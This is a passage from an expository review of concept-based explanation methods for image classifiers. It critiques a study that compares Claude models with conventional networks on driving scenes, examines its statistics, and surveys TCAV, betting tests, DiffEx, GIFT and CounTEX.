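Some of the agreement also comes from the study's design. A sequence ends when the classifier's label changes, so participants can't choose a later step. If Claude's label changes after one edit, a participant can only choose that edit or answer "None of the above", meaning that the label should not have changed at all. A classifier that switched to "Move" after any edit, even the removal of a cloud, would average 1, as would every participant who picked a step, so it would appear to agree almost perfectly with people. The share of "None of the above" answers would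 expose such a classifier, but the published averages don't show that share.

The sequences in the survey also exaggerated the contrast. EfficientNet needed about 4 edits in the full test but almost 6 in the survey, and ConvNeXt and Swin also had longer sequences than usual. Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed between 2.4 and 3.1 edits in the full test but only 2.2 in the survey. DenseNet's sequences were of typical length, so its gap of three edits isn't exaggerated in this way.

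A fairer test would give every classifier and participant the same sequences, and run each sequence to the end regardless of the classifiers' labels. The researchers could then compare the steps directly.

### Concepts or damaged pictures?

The researchers' claims about conventional networks vary in strength. In a September 2025 version of the paper, Spanos and colleagues called it "pointless" to explain DenseNet with human concepts. In the final version of that passage, they say more carefully that such explanations only partly match and that the finding may be limited to their data and measures. But in the conclusion, they still say that they "prove" a shared understanding between Claude and people that the conventional networks lack. On their project page, they blame the networks' dependence on unrelated factors such as colour and texture, but V-CECE never changed an object's colour or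 texture while leaving the object in place.

Damage to the photographs could explain much of the difference. Every edit repaints part of the picture, and Spanos and colleagues note that large objects are especially hard to remove cleanly. Cars in BDD100K are often large because they are close to the camera. In one of their examples, removing a big car left a visible flaw, although the classifier and people agreed that the label should change.

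Damage can delay a label change if the network responds to a smudge where the car used to be as if it were an obstacle. DenseNet might then respond to cars just as people do but be more affected by bad repairs. Damage can also cause a label change if five or six rounds of repainting produce a picture unlike any of the network's training images. The edit that finally changed the label would then provide no evidence about the object it removed.

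Some of the researchers' measurements fit this explanation. They tracked each classifier's confidence as the edits accumulated, using label probabilities for the conventional networks and the consistency of seven answers for Claude. Confidence fell for most classifiers, but the decline was less visible for the Claude models. The researchers describe these models as more robust to flaws, which is different from sharing people's concepts.

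They also compared the edited images with real ones using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much two sets of images differ in their overall statistics. A lower FID is better. On the driving scenes, FID was between 82 and 99 for DenseNet and between 43 and 63 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude's lower FID may result from its shorter edit sequences, since fewer edits leave more of the original photograph intact. On Visual Genome, where ResNet18 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed similar numbers of edits, FID was also similar, at 82 to 90 for ResNet18 and 79 to 91 for Claude.

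The number of edits can't fully explain how many images looked correct, because almost twice as many did for Swin as for EfficientNet, even though Swin's edit sequences were a little longer. What the generator had to remove probably also matters.

A simple control would be to repaint patches of empty road, sky or wall, matching the real edits in number and size. If DenseNet's label often changed after five such repaintings, damage would be enough to explain many of its label changes. Because BDD100K consists of videos, researchers could also avoid repainting by comparing frames from before and after the car in front drives off. Other things would change too, perhaps including the traffic light, but the pictures would be undamaged.

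### Claude's part in planning the edits

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of the classifiers tested, and it also helped plan the edits. It chose the next edit in the local order, and in all three orders it chose what should fill each gap and where new objects should go. The edited scenes may therefore have been easier for Claude to interpret than for the other classifiers.

The results give little support to this suspicion as far as the order is concerned. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the local order had the lowest success rate and needed the most edits, though it should have worked best there if Claude's choices had favoured Claude. It had the highest success rate and needed the fewest edits for all four conventional networks. Claude may still have gained an advantage from choosing what to put in the gaps, since no test used a different model for that job.

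The written instruction to the Claude models may have mattered more. It defined the label by whether the car had to stop or move, and included the line "Pay attention to the semantics that define each class." The people in the survey also knew what the labels meant. A conventional network is trained only on photographs and labels, so it has to infer the rule from them. If the labels recorded what drivers actually did, motion blur would have been a good cue.

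Claude and the participants may therefore have agreed partly because they were answering the same question. Giving Claude example photographs with neutral labels such as "A" and "B", and no explanation, would make its task more like DenseNet's. If Claude's label still changed when the car disappeared, that would be much stronger evidence for shared concepts.

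## Comparing scores and their spread across classifiers

For each classifier tested on the driving scenes, Spanos and colleagues also published the importance score of the most prominent concept, a plus-or-minus figure for that score, and the number of concepts with nonzero scores. They included these because the lists of removed objects don't show how much any one object dominated the edits.

| Classifier | Concepts with a non-zero score | Top score | Spread |
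|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28 | 0.40 | ±0.06 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 0.37 | ±0.05 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 27 | 0.32 | ±0.05 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 39 | 0.23 | ±0.04 |
| DenseNet-121 | 35 | 0.23 | ±0.04 |
| EfficientNet | 49 | 0.20 | ±0.03 |
| Swin | 55 | 0.17 | ±0.03 |
| ConvNeXt | 40 | 0.16 | ±0.03 |

The researchers interpret a high top score with few concepts as a sign that a classifier decides consistently, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking is the clearest case. They interpret a low top score with many concepts, such as Swin's, as a sign of randomness in the classifier's decisions.

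### What the spread measures

Spanos and colleagues call the spread a standard deviation, which normally measures how far individual values lie from their average. They give no formula for it in either the conference paper or a December 2025 revision, and they don't state how many photographs they used.

If the score is an average over photographs, the published spread of 0.05 is too small to be the standard deviation across individual photographs. Each photograph adds a whole number to the count, which is 0 if the edits remove no cars, 1 if they remove one, and perhaps 2 if they remove two. Whole numbers that average 0.37 vary least when 37 percent of them are 1 and the rest are 0. Their standard deviation is then √(0.37 × 0.63), or about 0.48, which is roughly ten times the published figure. (The square of a whole number is never smaller than the number itself, so the average square is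 at least 0.37. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, so it is at least 0.37 − 0.37², or 0.233.)

The spread makes more sense as a standard error, which estimates how much the average would vary across new samples of photographs. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of photographs. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a standard deviation of 0.48 and a standard error of 0.05 imply about 93 photographs. Across the classifiers, this estimate ranges from roughly 70 photographs (Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking) to 180 (EfficientNet). The number of photographs could differ because each classifier puts different photographs in the "Stop" class.

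This is a rough inference. A spread of 0.03 could be between 0.025 and 0.035 before rounding, which puts EfficientNet's number between about 130 and 260. The estimates are also minimums, because removing two cars from some photographs would increase the standard deviation. The researchers' term does not rule out this reading, because a common way to estimate a standard error is to recalculate the score on many random resamples of the photographs and take the standard deviation of the results.

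The formula's denominator is unclear, so the score might instead be an average over edits. The same argument would then imply 70 to 180 edits, which would come from only about 20 to 45 photographs, given the number of edits each classifier needed. But in their conference slides, Spanos and colleagues describe the ranking as based on "how often an object flips an image to the other class", which fits an average over photographs better.

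The spread might also come from repeating the procedure or from comparing the three edit orders. In either case, it would leave out the uncertainty from the choice of photographs, so the comparisons below would look more certain than they are. Repeated labelling alone can't explain the spread, because a conventional network normally gives the same image the same label.

### Which differences hold up

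If the spreads are standard errors, dividing the gap between two scores by the square root of the sum of their squared spreads gives the size of the gap in standard errors. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DenseNet, this is 0.14 ÷ √(0.05² + 0.04²), or about 2.2. If their true scores were equal, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores with and without thinking differ by about 1.0 standard error, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about 30 percent of the time. Spanos and colleagues write that the weights of the critical edits "fall sharply" with thinking, and they take this as confirmation that thinking adds randomness. The weights of other concepts may have fallen too, but the one published pair of scores is weak evidence of a sharp fall. The number of concepts also fell, from 28 to 27, which by the researchers' interpretation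 would mean slightly more consistency.

Eight classifiers make 28 pairs, and with that many comparisons a few large gaps are likely to appear by chance. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the usual 5 percent threshold by the number of comparisons, so a gap must reach about 3.1 standard errors to count as significant. On the rounded figures, only four pairs do: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking, each compared with Swin and ConvNeXt.

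The group averages are further apart, at 0.33 for the four Claude entries and 0.19 for the four conventional networks. That gap is more than four standard errors if the errors are independent. They probably aren't fully independent, since the classifiers labelled photographs from the same collection and two of the entries are the same Claude model. Still, chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

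Claude 3 Haiku is an exception to the pattern in the averages. It has the same top score and spread as DenseNet, and slightly more concepts. By the researchers' interpretation, it would be no more consistent than DenseNet, although its label changed after fewer edits. These figures therefore don't clearly distinguish vision-language models from conventional networks.

The table also omits the name of each top concept. Cars come first in the lists of common removals for the Claude models, but DenseNet's top score of 0.23 might belong to a different object, so equal top scores do not mean that two classifiers rely equally on cars.

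### Why the top score and the concept count can mislead

The top score is biased upwards because it is the highest of many noisy scores. Suppose a classifier has 30 concepts, each with a true score of 0.15 and a standard error of 0.03. If the errors are independent, the highest measured score will be about 0.21 on average, because chance will probably push at least one score well above 0.15. The bias is much smaller for a classifier with one concept that scores far above the rest, since that concept would come first anyway. The bias may therefore have made the conventional networks look slightly more consistent than they are, which would hide part of the difference that Spanos and colleagues describe. Choosing the top concept on half of the photographs and measuring its score on the other half would remove the bias.

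The concept count has a different problem, which is that it grows with the number of photographs, because a concept counts if it has a single net removal in the whole collection. If a concept has a 1 percent chance of being edited in any one photograph, the chance that it is edited at least once is about 50 percent with 70 photographs and 84 percent with 180. For a classifier with 30 such concepts, about 15 would count in the smaller sample and 25 in the larger one.

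In the published counts, the three classifiers with the smallest implied samples (about 67 to 93 photographs) have 27 to 31 concepts, while the three with the largest (about 150 to 180) have 40 to 55. The implied samples are too uncertain to prove that sample size explains the counts, but drawing the same number of photographs for every classifier would show whether it does.

The number of edits per photograph can also affect the scores and their spread. If the counts include only the edits that the program made, the program has more chances to edit a new concept when a classifier needs five edits than when it needs two. If the score is a share of all those edits, extra edits also lower the top score. In that case, multiplying the top scores by the average number of edits in the global order (5.37 for DenseNet and 2.65 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet) gives about 1.2 removals of the top concept per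 photograph for DenseNet and 1.0 for Claude, so DenseNet's lower score would not mean that its top concept came up less often.

A low score, even an accurate one, doesn't necessarily mean that a classifier decides at random. A careful classifier might stop for red lights in a third of the scenes, for pedestrians in another third and for cars in the rest. Its top score would be about 0.33. A crude classifier that chose "Stop" whenever it detected a car anywhere, even a parked one, would drive worse but could score close to 1, making it more consistent in the researchers' sense.

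A classifier can also respond consistently to cues outside the list of objects, such as the colours and textures that Spanos and colleagues blame. Counting objects would then make its consistent decisions look random.

### Significance tests for other concept scores

Researchers have worked on similar problems with TCAV, the older method, which uses small pushes towards a concept inside the network. To test whether stripes matter for "zebra", TCAV needs pictures of stripes and a random set of other pictures. A simple classifier learns to separate the two sets by the activity they cause in one layer of the network, which gives a direction for "striped". The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs where a small push in that direction would raise the network's "zebra" score.

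A different random set gives a slightly different direction, and even a meaningless direction can produce a high score. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which introduced the method, therefore recommends repeating the calculation with different random sets. A t-test then checks whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value expected if the concept has no consistent effect. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) instead compares the scores with those of directions learned from random pictures alone, and calls a concept meaningful only if the p-value is below 0.01.

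In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) ran the t-test on pairs that seemed unrelated, such as colours for "apron" and textures for "great white shark", and it found every pair significant. Their alternative shuffles the labels of the example pictures, so that "striped" no longer refers to stripes, and repeats the calculation up to 500 times. A concept passes only if its score is further from neutral than nearly all of the shuffled scores. This test flagged 5 percent of the apron pairs and 13 percent of the shark pairs, and none after a Bonferroni correction.

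Pfau and colleagues explain that the shuffled scores vary more than the t-test assumes. But they chose the unrelated pairs by intuition, and some of the "false" positives could be true, since a network might use texture to recognise a shark. Even so, a test that flags every pair does not help us decide which concepts matter.

More data does not always make these scores stable. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, showed that using ten times as many random pictures reduces the variance of the direction about tenfold, but the variance of the TCAV score often levels off. Each photograph counts toward the score as either a yes or a no, and for some photographs the concept's effect is so close to zero that a tiny change in the direction switches the result. They recommend dividing the random pictures among several runs and averaging the scores.

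Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) question that advice in *α-TCAV*, because each run then has fewer pictures and a noisier direction. They use all the pictures to compute one direction and replace the yes-or-no vote with a number between 0 and 1, so a photograph with almost no effect counts as about a half. Under their statistical assumptions, this can give the same average as several runs, with no more variance.

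A label change is also a yes-or-no vote, so a photograph near the dividing line may flip because of a small flaw in the repainting. Recording the change in the classifier's score would reduce this problem. For the Claude models, the share of the seven answers that were "Stop" could serve as the score. The levelling-off is less of a problem for counted edits than for TCAV, because flaws in separately repainted photographs should partly average out, whereas TCAV uses one direction for all its votes.

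A significant score is a poor measure of the size of an effect. In *Visual-TCAV*, De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) trained several networks on photographs of cucumbers, taxis and zebras. The share of training photographs with added letter tags ranged from none to all. They tested every network on the same 200 wrongly tagged photographs per class. The networks differed greatly in how often the wrong tag caused errors, but those trained with tags generally had high TCAV scores for both the tags and the objects. The researchers' own measure, which accounts for the size of the effect, followed these differences more closely.

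### Betting against a concept

Radiologists comparing two concepts with different importance scores need to know whether the difference is meaningful. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (Teneggi and Sulam, 2024) begins with this problem and addresses it with a betting game.

The bet is against the claim that a classifier's output is unrelated to a concept. For each photograph, the program records the output and an estimate of how strongly the concept is present. It then takes two photographs at a time and swaps their concept estimates. If the output and the concept are unrelated, the swapped pairs of output and estimate have the same distribution as the real ones, so no betting strategy can expect to profit from telling them apart.

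The bettor starts with 1 unit of money and stakes part of it in each round. In a fair game, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20, so reaching 20 rejects the claim at the 5 percent level. The bettor reaches 20 sooner when the concept is strong. If the money grew by 30 percent a round, it would take 12 rounds, but at 3 percent it would take 102. Teneggi and Sulam rank the concepts by how quickly the bettor reaches 20.

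When many concepts are tested, some bets will succeed by luck. The researchers therefore raise the threshold to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of mistakes among the concepts declared important. With 20 concepts and a 5 percent limit, the first concept must reach 400 units, the second 200 and the third about 133.

The researchers also test whether a concept adds anything once the others are known. A stick may be related to the label "dog" only because dogs often appear with sticks, and may add nothing once the tail and paws are taken into account. This stricter test needs more data. In one experiment, a network counted coloured digits in artificial images, so the researchers knew which digits mattered. With only 100 images, the test ranked the irrelevant blue twos above the relevant green fives. Also in this experiment, a version of the test with a simpler measure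 of difference almost never detected a relation, even when one existed. A non-significant result is therefore poor evidence that a concept is irrelevant.

Teneggi and Sulam compared eight vision-language models by how well their rankings of concepts agreed, giving more weight to disagreements near the top. On animal photographs, agreement averaged 0.50 on a scale from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). It was 0.36 when they ranked concepts with a simpler model fitted to the concept estimates. Comparing whole rankings uses much more information than comparing one top score per classifier. But the test uses unaltered photographs, so a significant concept may merely accompany the real cue.

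### A fairer comparison of two classifiers

In an invented example, classifiers A and B label the same collection of street photographs, and both label 150 of them "Stop". For each classifier, the program matches these 150 photographs with similar ones that the classifier labels "Move" and counts the removals of 30 concepts. Each photograph contributes at most one car removal.

| | B's edits remove a car | B's edits do not |
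|---|---|---|
| **A's edits remove a car** | 30 | 27 |
| **A's edits do not** | 6 | 87 |

"Car" scores 57/150 = 0.38 for A and 36/150 = 0.24 for B. Treated as two separate samples, the scores are 2.7 standard errors apart. But both classifiers were tested on the same scenes, and the 117 on which they agree don't affect which score is higher. In the other 33, the edits remove the car only for A in 27 and only for B in 6. Accounting for the pairing, the scores are 3.8 standard errors apart, so using the same photographs makes the comparison more precise here as well as fairer.

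To estimate the uncertainty, the program draws 150 scenes at random from the original 150, allowing repeats, and recalculates both scores and the difference between them. It repeats this 10,000 times. The middle 95 percent of the differences run from about 0.07 to 0.21. The program must draw whole scenes rather than single edits because edits to the same scene are related.

The same resamples show whether a ranking is stable. Suppose "pole" scores 0.20 for A and 0.22 for B, and the edits remove both a car and a pole in 12 scenes for A and 8 for B. Then "car" scores higher than "pole" in more than 99.9 percent of A's resamples but only about 63 percent of B's. The order is clear for A, but another sample could easily reverse it for B.

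Resampling the "Stop" scenes doesn't account for uncertainty from the choice of "Move" scenes they are matched to. If 40 "Stop" scenes match the same empty street, their 40 contributions depend on one photograph, and another "Move" scene might have given different edits. Repeating the matching with a random half of the "Move" scenes left out would show how much the scores depend on a few frequently matched scenes.

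To get a baseline, the program shuffles each classifier's "Stop" and "Move" labels among the photographs and repeats the matching and counting, 1,000 times in all. Even with shuffled labels, the scores may not average zero, because the nearest match may tend to be a plain scene with few unusual objects. For each shuffle, the program records the largest absolute score of any concept. Suppose this maximum exceeds 0.18 in only 5 percent of the shuffles for B. With 0.18 as the threshold, "car" and "pole" both pass, although their order is uncertain, while a concept with a score of 0.12 does not. This threshold already corrects for testing 30 concepts, because each maximum is taken over all 30. A Bonferroni correction would instead require a p-value below 0.0017 for each concept, which takes at least about 600 shuffles to establish.

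Passing this test shows that a concept is related to the classifier's labels but doesn't show that it causes them. To test causation, the program has to edit the images. If it removed every listed concept from every scene, one at a time, both classifiers would get the same number of edits. Repainted empty patches, the control suggested for the driving scenes, would replace shuffled labels as the baseline, because the program would no longer need to match photographs.

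## Edits found by generative models and named afterwards

Some researchers use a generative model to search for any change that alters the classifier's label, and a person or a language model then names the change. The aim is to find cues that nobody thought to list, such as motion blur, since deleting cars and poles could never show that DenseNet's label depends on it.

Naming these edits is difficult because an image generated to flip a classifier's label usually differs from the original in several ways, and perhaps only one of them caused the flip.

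### Shared edits that people have to name

StylEx, a method from 2021, searches for edits that change a classifier's output across many images. Its generator builds each image from a long series of numbers, many of which each control a single visible property, such as whether a face has glasses. Training penalises the generator when the classifier responds differently to a rebuilt image than to the original, so the generator has to keep the details that affect the classifier's output.

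The program then shifts one number at a time across many images and averages the change in the score of the target class. The number with the largest average effect ranks first. Before choosing the next, the program sets aside the images on which that shift had a large effect. Each rank is therefore computed on a different set of images, so the number ranked fifth could have a larger effect across the whole collection than the one ranked fourth.

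The result is a ranked list of unnamed edits, so someone has to look at the edited images and recognise that, say, the third edit adds glasses. *Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, 2025) argues that this takes a lot of time and, in medicine, a lot of expertise. It adds that such methods usually need a new generator for each classifier and work on only one kind of image, such as faces.

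Their own method, DiffEx, gets the names from a vision-language model. The model looks at a few images of, for example, birds and writes a hierarchy of properties, from "beak" to "beak shape" to "hooked". An image editor then applies each property to a set of images:

influence of a property = | average score after the edit − average score before it |

The program starts with the broad groups and keeps only the most influential. It then tries their subtypes and keeps a subtype only if it has more influence than its parent. This avoids many edits but can miss an effect. If one style of beard raised a classifier's "old" score and another lowered it, the average effect of "beard" might be near zero, and the program would test neither style.

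Adding a collar to an image made a classifier that tells cats from dogs much more likely to predict "dog". Kazimi and colleagues suggest that the dogs in the training photographs may have worn collars more often than the cats. Counting the collars in those photographs would test that explanation. Dervakos and colleagues ran a similar check on the cough recordings when they compared infection rates for men and women.

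DiffEx found the collar because the vision-language model had listed it. The method is therefore closer to testing a very long fixed vocabulary than to an open search.

Some of the listed properties also explain very little. For a classifier of healthy and diseased leaves, one of the top properties was "disease presence", and for a classifier of retinal disease, the first was "glaucoma". Even if adding a disease to a picture raises the score for disease, we still don't know which visible sign the classifier responds to. With an automatic list, an ophthalmologist doesn't have to name the edits, but would still have to look at the edited retinas to find out what the generator drew and whether it looks like glaucoma.

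Kazimi and colleagues also asked people to identify which property of a bird an explanation was showing. Participants were right 88.4 percent of the time with DiffEx, 76.5 percent with StylEx and 53 percent with heat maps. This measures how recognisable the edits are, and an edit can be easy to recognise even if it has almost no effect on the classifier.

### From flipped images to written hypotheses

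Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues (2024), in *GIFT*, let the generator search first, name the changes automatically, and then test the names. The journal version, published in 2026, keeps the same four stages:

1. A generator alters each image until the classifier's label changes.
2. A vision-language model compares the original with the altered image and describes the differences.
3. A language model reads all the descriptions, each marked with the direction of the label change, and proposes general rules, such as "class 1 contains a red object".
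4. An image editor adds the proposed concept to images that lack it and removes it from images that have it, and the classifier labels the results.

The first stage uses the classifier's internal calculations to steer the generator, so this version of the method would not work on a closed system such as Claude. The third stage uses many pairs of images because a single pair can be ambiguous. If a red metal ball turned brown and the label changed, the classifier could be responding to red objects, metal objects of a certain colour, or brown objects. Other pairs will rule out some of these explanations.

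The language model receives the labels only as "class 0" and "class 1", which makes it harder for the model to rely on common knowledge about, for example, old and young faces.

### How the check scores a hypothesis

Editing images takes a lot of computation, so the fourth stage begins by filtering concepts using unaltered images. A vision-language model records whether each image contains the concept. The program then calculates the percentage by which knowing the label reduces uncertainty about whether the concept is present. Zablocki and colleagues call this percentage directed information. It ranges from 0, when the label provides no information about the concept's presence, to 100, when the label fully determines it.

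Directed information measures correlation, and it can be high for a concept that affects few decisions. Suppose 10 of 100 faces labelled "old" have glasses and none of 100 labelled "young" do. Directed information is then about 18 percent, enough to pass the 15 percent threshold that the researchers used for faces, although 90 of the "old" faces got that label without glasses. The filter can also reject a real cause, because a concept equally common in both classes scores zero even if adding it would change many labels.

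The concepts that pass go to the image editor, and two scores summarise the label changes:

PNS = label changes in the predicted direction ÷ all images

CaCE = (label changes in the predicted direction − label changes in the opposite direction) ÷ all images

PNS estimates the probability that the concept is both a necessary and a sufficient cause of the label. CaCE (Causal Concept Effect) is the measure that Penzel and Denzler extended to gradual edits. If "glasses" is the proposed reason for "old", adding glasses should change the label from "young" to "old", and removing them should change it from "old" to "young".

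Like the importance score, both scores are counts divided by a total, but they count label changes that actually happened. The total includes images where the predicted change is impossible. A face without glasses that is already labeled "old" cannot become "old" when glasses are added, so a concept that accounts for only part of a class cannot score 100 percent.

When adding glasses changes the classifier's label for a face from "old" to "young", the opposite of the predicted change, either glasses have a different effect on that face or the editor changed something else. If there are many such opposite changes, some of the predicted changes may also be accidental.

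### Hidden rules in computer-drawn scenes

Zablocki and colleagues first tried the method on CLEVR, a collection of computer-drawn scenes of simple coloured objects. They trained two types of network on each of six rules, such as "contains a cyan object" or "contains a yellow rubber object". All 12 classifiers learned their rule, with accuracies between 96.3 and 99.3 percent.

In the February 2025 version of the paper, the language model proposed between one and six rules for each of the 12 classifiers, and the true rule ranked first for 11 of them. For two of those 11, the model proposed only the true rule, so there was nothing to rank. For the remaining classifier, which detected red metal objects, the model proposed "red object" (CaCE 42.9 percent) and "metal object" (11.6 percent). When the researchers combined the two by hand, the score rose to 61.6 percent.

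When a program described each image separately instead of describing the differences between paired images, the language model proposed the true rule for only 4 of the 12 classifiers. About 100 pairs were available for each classifier, but three were often enough.

These tests also show how accurate the check is, because the right answer is known. A correct rule should score close to 100 percent, since the label depends on almost nothing else, but the correct rules scored between 24 and 72 percent. For one classifier, the presence of metal matched the label almost perfectly in the original images (directed information was 88.9 percent), yet editing the metal objects gave a CaCE of only 24.2 percent.

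The shortfall probably comes from the editing. Rules that mentioned a colour scored 62 to 72 percent, while rules about material alone scored 24 to 37 percent. A scene with one metal object often has several, and the editor must remove them all to change the label. Metal may also be harder to draw than purple. The scores measure how easy a concept is to edit as well as how much it matters, so a low score is weak evidence against a hypothesis.

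Close scores also aren't enough to determine a rule's exact wording. For another classifier, "metal object" scored 37.4 percent and "red metal object" 36.4 percent, a difference of two images out of about 200.

### What makes a face "old"

The second test used a DenseNet-121 classifier that labels photographs of celebrities "old" or "young". The language model proposed 27 concepts linked to "old", and Zablocki and colleagues list them all in the first version of their paper, from November 2024. The filter rejected 21. Some were implausible, such as a low camera angle (0.1 percent) and a detailed background (0.2 percent). Others narrowly missed the threshold, including long and voluminous hair (14.9 percent), tired-looking eyes (13.4 percent) and grey hair (12.3 percent).

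The editor tested the other six on 200 faces. The 2025 version gives percentages, which convert into the following numbers of label changes:

| Concept | Directed information | Changes in the predicted direction | Changes in the opposite direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receding hairline | 29.9% | 10 | 6 |
| Neck wrinkles | 28.1% | 7 | 1 |
| Forehead wrinkles | 26.4% | 14 | 1 |
| Wrinkles around the eyes | 20.7% | 14 | 1 |
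| Glasses | 16.5% | 32 | 9 |
| Drooping eyelids | 15.4% | 8 | 3 |

The receding hairline had the strongest correlation with the label but the weakest evidence of an effect. If its edits had disturbed the classifier at random, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 6 would occur about 45 percent of the time. Its CaCE was 6.5 percent in the 2024 version and 2 percent in the 2025 version, so differences of a few points mean little.

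Glasses changed the most labels, and a split of 32 to 9 is too uneven to be chance. Zablocki and colleagues suspect that the classifier learned this bias from its training photographs, where glasses are correlated with the label "old". This is plausible, and DiffEx also found that glasses lower the "young" score of an age classifier. But glasses are easier to draw convincingly than a wrinkled neck, so they may have come first partly because the editor handled them well.

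Grey hair mattered far more than glasses to the age classifier that Bjøru and colleagues tested, but it had a CaCE of only 4.5 percent in the first version of GIFT. Differences between the classifiers or the generators could explain the disagreement. Running both generators on the same classifier would show which difference is responsible.

The researchers then combined concepts by hand. Glasses with wrinkles on the forehead and around the eyes had a PNS of 28.9 percent, the highest of any combination. They say that this gives a better understanding of the classifier, but the three concepts' separate scores (16, 7 and 7 percent) add up to 30, so there is little sign that the concepts reinforce each other. Glasses account for most of the effect. A receding hairline with forehead wrinkles, but without glasses, scored only 8.2 percent.

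### A left-lane bias in driving scenes

The third test used a classifier that decides whether a car can turn right. The creators of OCTET had trained it with a planted bias, labelling every scene with vehicles on the left "cannot turn right". (Vehicles on the left shouldn't normally prevent a right turn in these scenes.)

From about 150 pairs of images, the language model proposed 13 reasons for "cannot turn right". Ten had almost no correlation with the label, including red traffic lights, a wet road and pedestrians. The other three got these scores:

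| Proposed reason | PNS | CaCE |
|---|---|---|
| Dense traffic | 53% | 51% |
| Dense traffic in the left lane | 47% | 45% |
| Dense traffic close to the car | 29% | 27% |

The planted bias, vehicles in the left lane, ranked second, behind "dense traffic". Adding dense traffic probably puts vehicles in the left lane too, so the bias may have produced much of the top score. Someone who did not know about the bias could have stopped at "dense traffic", because it sounds like a sensible reason not to turn. Adding the same number of vehicles only on the right would show how much general traffic matters.

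The filter also nearly missed the bias. In the 2024 version, left-lane traffic had a directed information of 10.3 percent. The 2025 version gives the threshold for this test as 15 percent, which would have ruled out left-lane traffic before the editor changed any images.

Still, the search found the influence of traffic on the left, which a language model's guesses missed. When Zablocki and colleagues asked the model what biases a right-turn classifier might have, it listed 15 possibilities, such as the time of day, the weather and bicycle lanes, but not traffic on the left. This is a reason for caution about methods that start from a written description of the task, such as *CLASSIFIER-TO-BIAS* (Guimard, D'Incà and colleagues, 2025), which is meant to help people who have no labelled images.

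People also struggled to identify the bias. In an earlier OCTET study, participants who saw ordinary images and the classifier's labels did not identify it, while 65 percent of those who saw the altered images did. Zablocki and colleagues compare this with their own method, for which they report simply "yes", but they tested one classifier, and the researchers who judged the result knew what to look for.

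### When the description names the wrong thing

The main objection to naming edits afterwards is that the description may be wrong. A vision-language model can report a change that is typical of such pictures but did not happen. Zablocki and colleagues observed some of these errors, which they call hallucinations. The model can also report a real change that the generator made by accident. One description of a face ended with the difference that the person "appears younger", which restates the label change without explaining it.

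The instructions may also have steered the descriptions. For the driving scenes, they included one example pair with a list of differences written by hand. The first difference listed was a left lane that "was clear, now blocked by a car in the same direction", which is very close to the planted bias. The last was a brighter dashboard, and "dashboard is bright" was among the 13 proposed reasons. The generator may have brightened many dashboards, but the model may also have copied the example.

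When the researchers replaced the descriptions of differences between paired images with separate descriptions of each image, the language model no longer proposed the left-lane bias. They also switched to a different vision-language model and left out the example about the left lane. These changes weaken their conclusion that comparing pairs is essential. Repeating the original test with an example about something else, such as a pedestrian, would show whether the example mattered.

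The check answers much of the objection, because the classifier's response to the edits is separate evidence about a hypothesis, even if the example suggested it. The bright dashboard had a directed information of 0 percent and was not pursued. Left-lane traffic changed many labels when a different generator added it to other images or removed it from them, and only about 2 percent of the labels changed in the opposite direction.

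The check cannot recover a cue that the description left out. The program that described the CLEVR scenes could not report changes of shape or size, so the researchers did not test any rules about them. The success rate of 11 out of 12 applies only to rules the program could describe. Someone auditing an unfamiliar classifier cannot exclude such rules in advance, and the cues hardest to put into words, such as a slight change in texture, are the most likely to be left out.

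The editor may also change more than the named concept. Drawing glasses on a face repaints the skin around the eyes, where wrinkles might affect an age classifier's output. If the repainting alone made the classifier more likely to label a face as older, almost all the label changes would be in the predicted direction, so counting changes in the opposite direction would not reveal the problem. Repainting the same area without adding glasses would reveal it.

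### Adding concepts without changing the picture

*Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) avoids damaged pictures by leaving the pictures unedited. Its method, CounTEX, uses CLIP, which represents images and text as points in the same mathematical space. Subtracting the point for "A photo of object" from the point for "A photo of striped object" gives a direction for "striped" without anyone having to collect pictures of stripes.

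When an older method learns such directions from example pictures, the result depends on which pictures are collected. Kim and colleagues used two random sets of pictures for "stripe", and the resulting directions had a similarity of only 0.73, where 1 means identical. Pictures chosen to represent "green" also tend to contain grass, so the two concepts get mixed up.

To explain a label, CounTEX works in four steps:

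1. A small network translates the classifier's internal representation of the image into a point in CLIP's space.
2. The program adds or subtracts an amount of each concept.
3. A second network translates the new point back, and the rest of the classifier turns it into a label.
4. The program adjusts the amounts until the label changes, while keeping the total change small and the number of concepts low.

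The final amounts are the importance scores for that image. They can be positive or negative, like the score of Filandrianos and colleagues, and averaging them over many images would give a global explanation. One standard list supplied 1,197 concepts, and a user can add another concept by typing a word. As with DiffEx, only concepts on the list can be scored.

In one example, a classifier mistook a hippopotamus for a rhinoceros. According to CounTEX, correcting the mistake mainly required adding "water" and removing "field". The strongest evidence in the example came when Kim and colleagues then used an image editor to put the animal in water, and the label changed to "hippopotamus".

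Without such a picture, a person has nothing to inspect. The adjusted point may not correspond to any possible photograph. The direction for "water" may also include other things that CLIP associates with water, possibly hippopotamuses, so a high score for "water" could reflect those associations rather than the classifier's use of the background. For most classifiers, errors in the two translations add further uncertainty.

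Two papers from 2026 continue this work. *Zero Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision Critical Features* translates only the features that matter most to a decision, because a description of the whole image can include things that didn't influence it. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* tests each phrase by measuring how fast the prediction changes when the image's internal representation moves slightly towards that phrase. Like GIFT, this method checks the description, but it relies on a small change inside the network, so it has the same limitation as TCAV.

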